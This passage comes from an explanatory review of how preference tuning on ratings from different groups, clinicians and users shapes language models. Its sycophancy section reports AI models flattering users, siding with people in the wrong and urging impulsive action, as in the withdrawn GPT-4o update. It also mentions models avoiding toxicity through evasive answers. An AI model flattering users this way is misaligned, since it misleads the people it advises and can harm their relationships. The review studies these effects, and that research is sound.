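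Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' ratings, meaning GPT-4o mini answered "yes" about 5 percentage points more often. Models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those tuned on Black participants' ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those tuned on men's. All three differences were statistically significant.

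The researchers report that their technical choices had even stronger effects. Tuning lowered toxicity by 0.242 when they kept every rating, by 0.158 when they kept only the majority verdict for each answer, and by 0.039 when they kept only answers on which all raters agreed. Tuning on ratings from a five-point scale also lowered toxicity by 0.242, and from a two-point scale by 0.198. These figures compare a tuned model with an untuned one, while the group figures compare two tuned models, so the next table compares them on the same basis.

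| Ratings behind the two models | Measure | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Liberals' or conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White or Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| Every rating or the average | Toxicity | 0.013 |
| Every rating or the majority verdict | Toxicity | 0.084 |
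| Every rating or unanimous verdicts only | Toxicity | 0.203 |

The choice of rating scale affected toxicity about as much as the choice between women's and men's ratings, and some ways of merging ratings affected it considerably more. The emotional awareness figures are on a different scale, so they are only roughly comparable.

In one experiment by Ali and colleagues, tuning a model on ratings of either toxicity or emotional awareness changed both qualities. Tuning on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as tuning on emotional awareness ratings did (0.083). Tuning on emotional awareness alone lowered toxicity by about 0.15. A developer who tunes for one quality should therefore expect the other to change, whichever group supplies the ratings. Ali and colleagues also conclude, from a separate experiment, that a group's ratings changed only the quality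 its members had rated. For example, models tuned on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness (p = 0.86). But the gaps between groups were small even on the qualities they had rated, so any smaller gap on the other quality would have been hard to detect.

That experiment also compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that has a model write several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above their average. Using toxicity and emotional awareness ratings together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. This difference is hard to interpret because the paper does not explain where GRPO's scores came from. It defines the reward as a person's rating of the answer, but nobody had rated the new answers that the models wrote during training.

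### Why more generous raters produced lower-scoring models

Conservative and Black participants rated answers as more emotionally aware, yet the models tuned on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Both results are possible because a group's average rating shows how generous its members are, while DPO trains the model on which answers they prefer to others. If a group rated every answer one point higher, the order of the answers would stay the same, and so would the training pairs. The following invented example shows how a group can give higher ratings while the model tuned on them scores lower.

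| | Answer that names the user's anger | Answer that offers practical advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's rating | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Group B's rating | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

Group B gives higher ratings, but the model tuned on those ratings learns to offer practical advice. If the judge's criterion is whether an answer names the user's feelings, that model will get the lower score, even though group B may consider its answers emotionally aware.

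Generous ratings may also have worsened the models' scores more directly. A rater who agrees that nearly every answer is emotionally aware gives little information about which answers are best, and many of the answers she approves of will not meet a stricter judge's standard. The results for men are consistent with this explanation, since men rated answers as less toxic and the models tuned on their ratings were more toxic. In all three comparisons, the more generous group's models scored worse.

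Ali and colleagues attribute the shifts to fundamental differences in how groups evaluate harm and emotional quality. Their data can't distinguish that explanation from one group rating more generously, or from chance differences in the answers each group saw. A useful test would be whether each group's variant predicts that group's held-back ratings better than the other group's variant does. Gao and colleagues ran similar tests on their German models, but Ali and colleagues scored their variants only with GPT-4o mini.

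### Whose standard the judge applied

GPT-4o mini was instructed to act as a fairness and safety researcher and given a definition of toxic language as rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks, especially on cultural, racial or gender groups. Participants had read a similar definition and each decided what counted as rude or disrespectful, but the final scores depended on GPT-4o mini's interpretation alone.

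The researchers checked the judge against two human experts, who rated 50 answers and agreed with it 85 per cent of the time on average. With so few answers, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and the figure isn't corrected for chance agreement. More importantly, agreement with two experts doesn't show whether the judge's ratings match those that Black or conservative participants would give. Nobody from those groups rated the models tuned on their group's ratings.

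Systematic mistakes by the judge could create a difference between two variants, although random ones would tend to hide it. If GPT-4o mini missed emotional awareness in 5 of every 100 answers from the conservatives' variant but in none from the liberals' variant, that alone would produce the reported gap.

Other research gives some reason to suspect such a bias. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. They measured how far the models' predictions were from the ratings of different groups of people, using the same kind of distance as Yang's study of reward models. When not told whose view to take, the models came closest to White and college-educated raters, and matched men and women about equally well. Among models tuned to follow instructions,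 as GPT-4o mini is, the distances for White and Black raters differed by an average of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings one step along the five-point scale.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, tested GPT-4o mini, which was not tuned separately on different groups' ratings, and two other models on four sets of ratings. The models' agreement with raters differed only slightly between demographic groups, with estimated rates between 46 and 55 per cent. The group the models agreed with more also changed from one dataset to another. All three models agreed more with white raters about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white raters in one of the toxicity datasets. The amount of disagreement among raters about a text predicted the models' agreement with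 them far better than the raters' demographic groups did.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. On the same sets of offensiveness and politeness ratings, both found that models were closer to white raters. A bias of a few percentage points could matter here because the differences between Ali and colleagues' variants are also only a few points, though Brown and colleagues reasonably consider a difference of that size too small to be a substantial concern for most labelling work. Neither study measured emotional awareness or compared liberals with conservatives, so the likely direction of any bias in those comparisons is unknown.

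A judge's score also depends on how the researcher sets up the judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 240 designs for judging sentiment and toxicity. Only 7 per cent differed from human ratings by more than 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, but the choice of design could still change which model ranked higher. On that scale, 0.3 points is 5 per cent of the range, again about the size of the gaps between groups. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that different judges often disagreed about the same output, although they were more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on unsafe financial advice. If this pattern carries over, GPT-4o mini's toxicity scores are probably more trustworthy than its scores for emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues used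 one judge and one prompt for each quality, so they could not check whether another design would have given the same result.

When Occhipinti and colleagues told judge models to take a group's perspective, the models' predictions moved towards the ratings of majority groups but away from those of minority groups, especially for offensiveness. In one example, four women's ratings of a comment ranged from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive", but a Llama model told to answer as a woman gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84 per cent.

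*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) instead asks the model to estimate what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic. A percentage allows for disagreement within the group, but it is still the model's estimate. The German study asked members of the group to compare the tuned and untuned models' writing, which is slower but measures their standard directly.

### Whether including everyone made the models safer

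Ali and colleagues argue that inclusive methods improve safety, so developers do not have to choose between the two. Their main evidence is that keeping every rating lowered toxicity 53 per cent more than majority voting did. They take this to mean that disagreement between raters contains information about safety that majority voting discards.

But keeping every rating also gave the models more training data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 answers. Majority voting, averaging and picking one rater at random each leave one rating per answer. Keeping only the answers on which raters were unanimous, about 15 per cent, leaves about 260 ratings. If the researchers trained on each set for the same number of passes, the larger sets would have moved the models further from their starting point, regardless of what the ratings were.

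| Method | Ratings or verdicts | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority verdict | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous verdicts only | about 260 | −0.039 |

The amount of data can't fully explain the results, because averaging did much better than majority voting with the same number of verdicts. Averaging doesn't preserve disagreement either, since it turns three conflicting ratings into one number, but it did almost as well as keeping all three.

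A more likely explanation is that majority voting works badly with three raters and five options. If the raters answer "strongly disagree", "disagree" and "strongly agree", there is no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. The result is then one person's rating, which may be why majority voting did little better than picking a rater at random. Averaging would take account of all three ratings and give "neutral". So the experiment gives good reason to avoid majority voting with few raters, but it doesn't show that minority views in particular made the models less toxic.

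To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give every method the same amount of training data. They would also need more raters per answer, as Community Alignment has for some of its prompts, so that a majority usually exists.

The comparison of rating scales has a similar weakness. Participants used only the five-point scale, and the researchers later converted their answers to three-point and two-point scales. The two-point version dropped every neutral rating and treated "agree" and "strongly agree" as the same, so it contained less information. People given only two options may think about them differently. The reported p-values are also puzzling. They are almost identical (0.0141 and 0.0140), even though the five-point scale beat the two-point scale by 0.044 and the three-point scale by only 0.017. The paper calls only the result against the three-point scale marginal.

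The merging experiment compared five methods of using ratings from the same 1,095 people, so it provides little evidence about the effect of recruiting a more diverse sample. The experiment that did vary the raters does not support the claim. By GPT-4o mini's standard, the models tuned on Black and conservative participants' ratings were less emotionally aware. Anyone who accepts that standard must conclude that giving these groups more influence makes a model worse on this measure. Rejecting it avoids that conclusion but also removes the evidence that the other variants were better.

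Agreement within the groups was also low. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both women and men. The figure for Black participants probably rests on only about 100 answers, because few answers would have had two or more Black raters. Because agreement was this low, knowing that a rater was a woman gave only a rough idea of how she would rate a particular answer. A variant tuned on women's ratings still pools many conflicting opinions, and a majority vote may discard dissenting ratings from any group.

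Finally, the prompts covered a narrow subject, and many were hostile. Models without safety restrictions can become much less toxic on such prompts, so the gains may be smaller for a model that already has safety training, or on subjects where toxicity is rare. A model can also avoid toxicity by giving bland or evasive answers. Participants rated the original answers for helpfulness, but the researchers did not measure the helpfulness of the tuned models, so it is unknown whether the less toxic models were also less useful.

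## Counselling and autism support: clinicians' standards against users' approval

Someone who asks a chatbot for personal advice can tell at once whether the answer is clear and kind, but may not learn for weeks whether the advice was good. Therapists and job coaches have seen how similar advice worked out for other people, but they don't have to live with the results. When users and professionals disagree about which answer is better, a developer has to decide whose judgement to train the model on.

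### Autistic workers and a job coach on the same advice

In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) had 11 autistic workers ask GPT-4 and a graduate student posing as a chatbot about communication at work. The researchers hid the student's role so that participants would feel free to criticise. Nine of the participants were women, their ages ranged from 20 to 50, and most had a university degree. Each participant had two conversations with GPT-4 and two with the student, each lasting up to ten minutes, and rated every conversation from 1 to 7.

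| Average rating | GPT-4 | Disguised student |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.75 | 4.20 |
| Understanding of the participant | 6.05 | 4.75 |
| Intention to use again | 6.00 | 4.35 |
| Dependability | 5.55 | 4.40 |

Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4 overall. Because GPT-4's answers had been longer than the student's, the researchers matched the lengths and delayed GPT-4's answers for the last five participants. These five still found GPT-4 more helpful, by 2.2 points compared with 1.0 among the first six, but the groups are too small to show that the gap grew. The student was not a professional adviser, so the study doesn't show whether participants would prefer GPT-4 to a trained job coach.

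Nine participants liked how GPT-4 laid out its answers, often as numbered steps. Seven liked its speed, and six valued the privacy. Jang and colleagues note that many of these qualities concern how the advice was given rather than its content. They still mattered to people with few alternatives. Five participants said they had no one they could rely on for this kind of help, and one described her husband's reactions as "pretty hurtful".

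A counsellor and job coach who runs a job-training programme for autistic students then read the transcripts. She found that much of GPT-4's advice, such as keeping a written record of a conflict with a supervisor, was close to her own. But its advice to "be approachable" didn't include how to do that, and non-autistic people might take it to mean making eye contact, which many autistic people find hard. The advice also included embracing one's unique qualities, although some autistic people have got into trouble at work for doing so. It covered how to ask a supervisor for accommodations but not what to do if the supervisor refused.

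Tuning a model on the participants' preferences could have produced different behaviour from tuning it on the counsellor's. The student often asked for more detail before giving advice, while GPT-4 usually guessed the context and answered at once. Seven participants found the student's questions off-putting, but the counsellor and four participants were concerned about GPT-4's unfounded assumptions. A model tuned on the majority's ratings might therefore learn to skip necessary questions.

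The study doesn't show who was right, because nobody followed up to see whether the advice worked. Only one professional took part, and she had apparently coached the student beforehand, so her approval of the student's answers was not independent. Her criticisms were of the 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may do better. Two participants told GPT-4 they were autistic, which made the questionable advice less common but didn't eliminate it.

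### When approval rewards flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear, even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

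OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower than a frank one on the main signal but 0.6 points higher on users' thumbs. If the thumbs count half as much as the main signal, the frank answer's combined score is 0.1 higher. If they count 0.8 times as much, the flattering answer's is 0.08 higher. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, this change in weight would raise the share of flattering answers after ideal tuning from 27 to 69 per cent.

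Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users (an A/B test). The users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company's standard evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this "the wrong call" and said it would in future block a release over such concerns even if A/B tests were favourable.

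In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when bad advice eventually disappoints people, but not when they never find out it was bad or come to depend on the praise. It's also unclear from the episode how much of the damage came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

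Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models on average told 51 per cent of them that they were not at fault.

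The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a dispute, imagined themselves in it and saw either a flattering answer that took their side or a frank one that didn't. In the other, 800 people talked with a flattering or a frank model for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The following table shows the estimated effect of flattery on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
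|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. They became less willing to apologise or change their own behaviour, possibly because its replies contained less about the other person and their point of view.

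Tuning can magnify the small difference in rated quality. The margin of error in the second experiment implies that individual ratings varied by about 1.4 points around their average. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the flattering model would be higher than one of the frank model about 59 per cent of the time. By Slocum and colleagues' result, ideal tuning with β at 0.1 would turn that 59 per cent preference into about 97 per cent flattering answers. A real developer would combine such ratings with other signals, as OpenAI does, but even a mild preference for flattery is enough to cause trouble.

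These experiments measured people's intentions just after the conversation, not their later behaviour. Neither had a group that received no advice, so part of the difference may come from frank answers that made people doubt themselves. Reddit users' judgments set the standard for who was wrong, and in the second experiment nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts. Some participants may have been in the right, and agreeing with them would not have been sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues also did not specifically recruit autistic people or people in counselling. But because participants were randomly assigned, the experiments give good evidence that an answer can make people less inclined to mend a relationship even as they rate it more highly.

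### PsyCoPref: counselling principles applied by a language model

If approval is unreliable, developers can ask professionals what a good answer looks like. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) did this for counselling with a dataset called PsyCoPref. Co-authors with expertise in social work and psychiatry helped write seven principles for judging answers. Under the four basic principles, an answer should show empathy, address the client's own situation, be clear and avoid harmful content. Under the other three, which come from counselling theory, it should encourage clients to explore their thoughts, support their autonomy and confidence, and suit their stage in the process of change.

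The researchers collected 26,483 messages from existing mental health datasets. For each message, four language models drawn at random from a pool of 20 each wrote a reply as a therapist. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each of the seven principles, and the researchers averaged the scores. They then paired replies whose averages differed by at least one point, which gave 34,329 training pairs.

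Averaging treats all seven principles as equally important. A reply that scored 1 for avoiding harm and 5 on the other six would average 4.4, so it would beat a reply that scored 3 throughout, and the gap would be large enough for a training pair. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights should ideally vary with the clinical case.

Two psychotherapists hired for the study judged 200 of the pairs using the same principles. They agreed with each other on 87 per cent of pairs and with GPT-4o's labels on an average of 88.5 per cent. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, the first figure gives a kappa of 0.74, far higher than in the general preference datasets. But these pairs excluded close calls, which made agreement easier. The German text simplification study, by contrast, asked experts and readers to choose between two good sentences. The therapists' judgments suggest that GPT-4o applied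 the principles much as a therapist would in clear cases, but they don't show that the principles identify replies that help clients.

The researchers tuned two Llama models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters, in two ways. One was ordinary DPO on the finished pairs. The other was several rounds of DPO, in each of which the model wrote eight replies to each of 6,400 messages and a reward model trained on PsyCoPref picked the best and worst as a new training pair. This lets the model learn from its own current mistakes instead of from other models' replies. The next table shows how often GPT-4o, applying the seven principles, preferred the larger Llama model's replies to GPT-4o's own.

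| Llama 3.1 8B | No length limit | Replies about as long as GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| DPO | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| Repeated DPO | 87.0% | 77.0% |

Length evidently explains part of the 87 per cent, though the repeated method still won clearly without that advantage. The same two therapists preferred the model's replies to GPT-4o's in a sample of 200 comparisons, and their judgements matched GPT-4o's in 82.5 per cent of cases, so the model is unlikely to have merely learned to write replies that GPT-4o rates highly.

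Everyone who judged the replies used the same seven principles, and no clients took part. The messages came from people who had described their problems, but the researchers didn't ask such people which replies they would find useful. The researchers tested only single replies, not the long relationship on which therapy depends, and they say a therapist should review the model's replies before any client sees them.

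The principles may also permit sycophancy. They include validating the client's feelings and building confidence, but none explicitly covers challenging a mistaken belief. In one example, a client describes growing paranoia, including a fear that family members might kill her. Zhang and colleagues prefer their model's reply to GPT-4o's because it acknowledges her distress in more detail and explores it with her. Neither reply suggests a medical assessment. That omission may be acceptable in a draft for a therapist to correct, but it would be serious in a reply sent straight to the client.

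### TD-DPO: tuning a model not to agree with an autistic child

Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, took a stricter view of agreement. They wanted a model that could conduct teaching sessions in Chinese with autistic children, following Applied Behavior Analysis (ABA), which breaks a skill into small steps. The clinician gives an instruction, waits for the child to respond, then rewards a correct response or corrects a wrong one and offers help. Praising a wrong answer could teach the child the wrong thing.

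The researchers defined two kinds of sycophancy. A model might affirm a factual mistake, for example by saying "yes" when a child calls apples blue. Or it might abandon its question and follow the child onto another subject. They based these criteria on clinical practice and wrote them into instructions for GPT-4.1, which did most of the work:

- GPT-4.1 took real clinical dialogues and replaced the child's last response with an invented wrong or evasive one.
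- An earlier model, already fine-tuned on such dialogues, replied as the clinician.
- GPT-4.1 judged the reply. If it was sycophantic, GPT-4.1 changed as little as possible to produce a better version. If it was acceptable, GPT-4.1 produced a worse one.

An expert with four years' experience in autism intervention removed pairs that broke ABA rules, leaving 912 pairs for training and 182 for testing. The expert also revised the test pairs.

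Small edits cause a problem for ordinary DPO. Suppose the rejected reply is "That's right. What colour is an apple?" and the preferred reply is "Not quite. What colour is an apple?" Only the opening is wrong, but DPO penalises the whole rejected reply, including the perfectly good question. TD-DPO, short for Token-level Difference DPO, calculates the rejected reply's score as:

log π_weighted(l|x) = Σ w_t × log π(l_t | x, l_<t)

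Here l_t is the t-th token (a word or word fragment) of the rejected reply, and l_<t is everything before it. The weight w_t is 2 for tokens that differ from the preferred reply and 0.5 for tokens the two replies share. If training has lowered the log-probability of the changed and shared parts by the same amount, the weights raise the changed part's share of the penalty from 50 to 80 per cent.

The researchers tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The following results are for Qwen2.5, as judged by GPT-4.1 and a human expert with three years' experience.

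| Qwen2.5 7B | Replies without sycophancy, GPT-4.1 | Replies without sycophancy, human expert | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 36.3% | 35.2% | 0.82% |
| SFT on clinical dialogues | 58.2% | 57.1% | 0.98% |
| Ordinary DPO | 86.8% | 87.9% | 4.13% |
| TD-DPO | 92.3% | 92.9% | 0.33% |

Most of the improvement came from the preference pairs. In the human expert's judgement, the new weighting corrected only about nine more of the 182 replies than ordinary DPO did, a difference that could partly be luck. Its clearer advantage was avoiding the repetition that ordinary DPO introduced. GPT-4o, with no special training, avoided sycophancy in only 25.8 per cent of replies, so a general chatbot would be a poor substitute by this standard.

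For a longer test, GPT-4o simulated an autistic child in 50 conversations of 20 turns, and three clinicians rated the results. The TD-DPO model scored 3.27 out of 4 for following ABA, closer to real clinicians than any other version. But a test with a simulated child can't show whether a real child would learn or become upset. Lai and colleagues report no judgements by autistic people, and they acknowledge that they have no clinical outcomes and that the model is not ready for clinical use.

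### Where clinical standards may be wrong

Most people would agree that a teacher shouldn't tell a child that apples are blue, but it is less obvious that a child who changes the subject is always avoiding the task. Asked the colour of an apple, a child might say that bananas are yellow, ask for candy or say, "I want to find my mom." The instructions to GPT-4.1 give all three as examples of evasion. A model fails the test if it takes up any of these subjects or says "it's okay" without correcting the child.

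A child who asks for her mother may be avoiding the question, frightened or tired, and the written sentence alone doesn't show which. A kind adult might reassure her before returning to the apple, but the instructions for good replies don't ask for this. They tell the model to stay on topic, repeat or simplify the question, and offer help with it. Tuning on these pairs could therefore teach a model to ignore a child's distress, and doing so would raise its published score.

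The two sets of professional standards also differ. PsyCoPref rewards validation and respect for the client's autonomy, while TD-DPO penalises reassurance and keeps the clinician in control of the subject. Counselling an adult and teaching a child are different tasks, so each standard could be right in its own setting. A developer who wants to tune a model to a clinical standard therefore has to choose a profession, a method and a purpose.

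Autistic adults have objected to advice that starts from other people's idea of normal communication. One participant in the study by Jang and colleagues said that such help usually comes from a non-disabled, non-autistic point of view and "never" addresses her needs or those of her community. The researchers argue that professionals tend to encourage a workable degree of conformity, sometimes against a client's natural inclinations, and that some autistic people believe this promotes masking, or hiding autistic traits to fit in.

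The job coach in that study only partly fits this description. She criticised GPT-4 for assuming that its users were not autistic, and her warning about "unique qualities" reflected what happens in many workplaces. An autistic worker might accept that the warning is true of her employer and still want help changing the employer's behaviour instead of her own. *NeuroBridge* (2025) similarly criticises most language-model tools for people with communication needs for encouraging users to adapt to dominant social norms. Its own system is meant to help non-autistic people understand autistic communication.

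Autistic people don't all want the same thing either. Many of Jang and colleagues' participants welcomed a patient explanation of unwritten rules, but two were reluctant to rely on the chatbot for much of what they faced, partly because they wanted to speak in their own voice. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 social media posts by people who identified themselves as autistic. Some used ChatGPT to manage their emotions or to plan and organise, and the title suggests that at least one used it to make their writing more acceptable to others. People who post about ChatGPT may be unusually enthusiastic about it, but their use of it to fit in shows that adapting to others can be a user's own goal as well as a clinician's.

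*Reimagining Support* (2025) surveyed 200 autistic adults about using AI to cope with negative self-talk. It notes that professionals recommend therapy for this but that many autistic people find therapy difficult. A model that closely copies a therapist could reproduce whatever made therapy hard for them. A developer would then learn something useful from their preference for another style, even if their approval couldn't show that the advice was sound.

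Autistic adults could help find such problems before training. In the TD-DPO study, one expert checked whether about 1,200 pairs followed ABA. A panel of autistic adults could review the same pairs and mark the responses they would read as fear, tiredness or a reasonable request. They can't be sure what a particular child means, and adults who can do this work may have different needs from children who speak little. But they could challenge the definition of a good reply, which the clinicians who scored the TD-DPO model weren't asked to do.

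## One shared model, a variant for each group, or one model that adapts

A developer with ratings from blind pedestrians, autistic workers or readers with intellectual disabilities still has to decide how many models to build. It can tune one general model on these ratings combined with everyone else's, a separate variant on each group's ratings, or a single model that adapts its answers to each group.

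A general model is trained on the most data, so much of the random error in people's choices cancels out. But it is tuned to pooled preferences, and more data of the same mix brings it no closer to what a smaller group wants. A variant is tuned to that group's own preferences, but it learns from far fewer judgements, and someone must decide who receives it. A person who gets the wrong variant may be worse off than with the general model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* adds that a developer needs a shared model when it can't tell which type of user it is serving, and may prefer one when a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

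### What inconsistent raters cost

How much data a variant needs depends on how consistently its raters choose. Suppose a rater gives her true preference with probability s and otherwise guesses, picking each answer half the time. If she sees the same pair twice, she gives her true preference both times with probability s², and then she agrees with herself. In every other case at least one choice is a guess, so she agrees with herself half the time. Her rate of agreement is s² + (1 − s²)/2. With chance agreement at 50 per cent, this gives:

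kappa = (agreement − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = s²

Guessing also makes the group's preference harder to detect. Suppose its members truly prefer the shorter answer in 60 per cent of pairs, a lead of 10 percentage points over an even split. Guesses pull the observed rate towards 50 per cent, which reduces the lead to 10 × s points. Random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so a lead half as large takes four times as many comparisons to detect. In general, guessing multiplies the number needed by 1/s², which is 1/kappa. The last column below shows how many comparisons would put the observed rate two standard errors away from 50 per cent.

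| Kappa | Choices that are true preferences | Data needed, relative to a perfectly consistent rater | Comparisons needed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 87% | 1.3 | 133 |
| 0.38 | 62% | 2.6 | 263 |
| 0.06 | 24% | 17 | 1,667 |

In the German simplification study, the experts' kappas ranged from about 0.38 to 0.75, while the participants with intellectual disabilities averaged 0.07, close to the bottom row. At the speeds recorded in the study's final evaluation, the participants would need about 28 hours to make 1,667 comparisons, and an expert with a kappa of 0.75 would need about 45 minutes to make 133.

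The calculation assumes that each rater has a stable preference, that her guesses are independent, and that her choices are balanced, so that chance agreement is 50 per cent. A rater who always presses the right-hand button breaks the independence assumption. The formula also treats every pair as equally hard, although near-ties probably produce more guesses. If pairs with a clearer contrast raised the share of true preferences from 24 to 48 per cent, the number of comparisons needed would fall to a quarter.

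The multiplier for the German participants is very uncertain. Their kappa is an average over ten people with about 42 repeated pairs each, so its standard error is about 0.05. The true kappa could be 0.16, which would require six times the data, or so close to zero that no realistic amount would be enough.

Collecting more comparisons averages out guesses, but it doesn't help if the model is being tuned to the wrong preferences. If experts and readers want different things, 133 consistent choices by an expert will clearly show what experts want, but not what readers want.

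### Telling one model which group it is serving

A developer can avoid building separate variants by adding the rater's group to the prompt and tuning one model on everyone's comparisons. The DPO loss stays the same, except that the prompt x becomes x_g, the prompt plus a description of group g. The model can then learn that two groups rank the same two answers differently, and learn what the groups have in common, such as a dislike of factual errors, from all the data at once.

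ComPO conditions a model on the rater's community in this way. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, by Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, describes Group Preference Optimization as adding a transformer module that works from a sequence of example prompts, answers and group preferences. This suits a group with few ratings, because the examples can go into the model's input without a full round of tuning.

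Adding a label doesn't give a small group more influence over training. If blind people supply 2 per cent of the comparisons, they account for about 2 per cent of the average loss, and the model can do well overall while largely ignoring their label.

### Protecting the group a model serves worst

Ramesh and colleagues change what training tries to minimise. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all comparisons, while their method minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

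minimise over models: the largest, over groups g, of (average DPO loss on group g's comparisons)

They abbreviate the method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to group relative policy optimization, the reinforcement learning method that Ali and colleagues tried.

During training, the method gives each group a weight. For each comparison from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the model in proportion to the group's weight. The full method also corrects for group size. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.9 and 0.4, and η is 1. After one comparison from each, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38. If the losses stay the same, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 after another comparison from each.

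Ramesh and colleagues tested this on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Google's Gemma 2B model. For each question, they treated the country's most popular answer as the preferred one and a random other answer as the rejected one. Compared with ordinary preference tuning, their method lowered loss and raised accuracy for the worst-served country, and narrowed the gaps between countries. If the results follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, Egypt and Japan were the worst served at first. Japan had the most questions (712) and China the fewest (309), so giving extra weight to small groups would not have singled out the worst-served countries.

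A group's target can also leave out the views of many of its members. On this test, a model that always gave a country's most popular answer would score perfectly, even if 45 per cent of the population rejected that answer. The researchers acknowledge that protecting the worst-served group often lowers the average or the best group's result, and that their method has no significant advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

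MaxMin-RLHF has a similar aim but first learns a separate reward function for each group. It then looks for the model whose lowest group reward is as high as possible. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* raises a basic objection to this. Because only the gaps between rewards affect choices, comparisons can't reveal a constant added to all of one group's rewards. But that constant can change which group has the lowest reward, as in this invented example:

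| | Answer A | Answer B | Better by lowest reward | Better by average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's rewards, group 2's rewards | 4 and 1 | 0 and 3 | A | A |
| The same, with 5 added for group 1 | 9 and 1 | 5 and 3 | B | A |

Both rows fit the comparisons equally well. The paper proves that, under weak conditions, the only way to combine the groups' rewards for an answer without this ambiguity is a weighted sum, such as the plain average. A developer can still use the lowest reward, but must set each group's zero point using something other than comparisons.

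Measuring loss, as Ramesh and colleagues do, avoids this problem because loss depends only on the gap between two answers. But it creates another problem when one group chooses less consistently. With a kappa of 0.75, even a perfect model can predict only 93 per cent of choices, and its average loss can't fall below about 0.25. With a kappa of 0.06, those limits are 62 per cent and about 0.66. A method that shifts weight towards the group with the highest loss would keep favouring the inconsistent group long after the model had learned all it could from that group's choices.

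### Discovering groups from their choices

These methods require the developer to know each rater's group. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, try to find the groups from the choices alone. Their method, EM-DPO, starts with several copies of the SFT model, one for each hidden type of rater, and repeats two steps. It first estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each type:

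probability of type k ∝ (share of raters in type k) × (probability that model k gives to all of this rater's choices)

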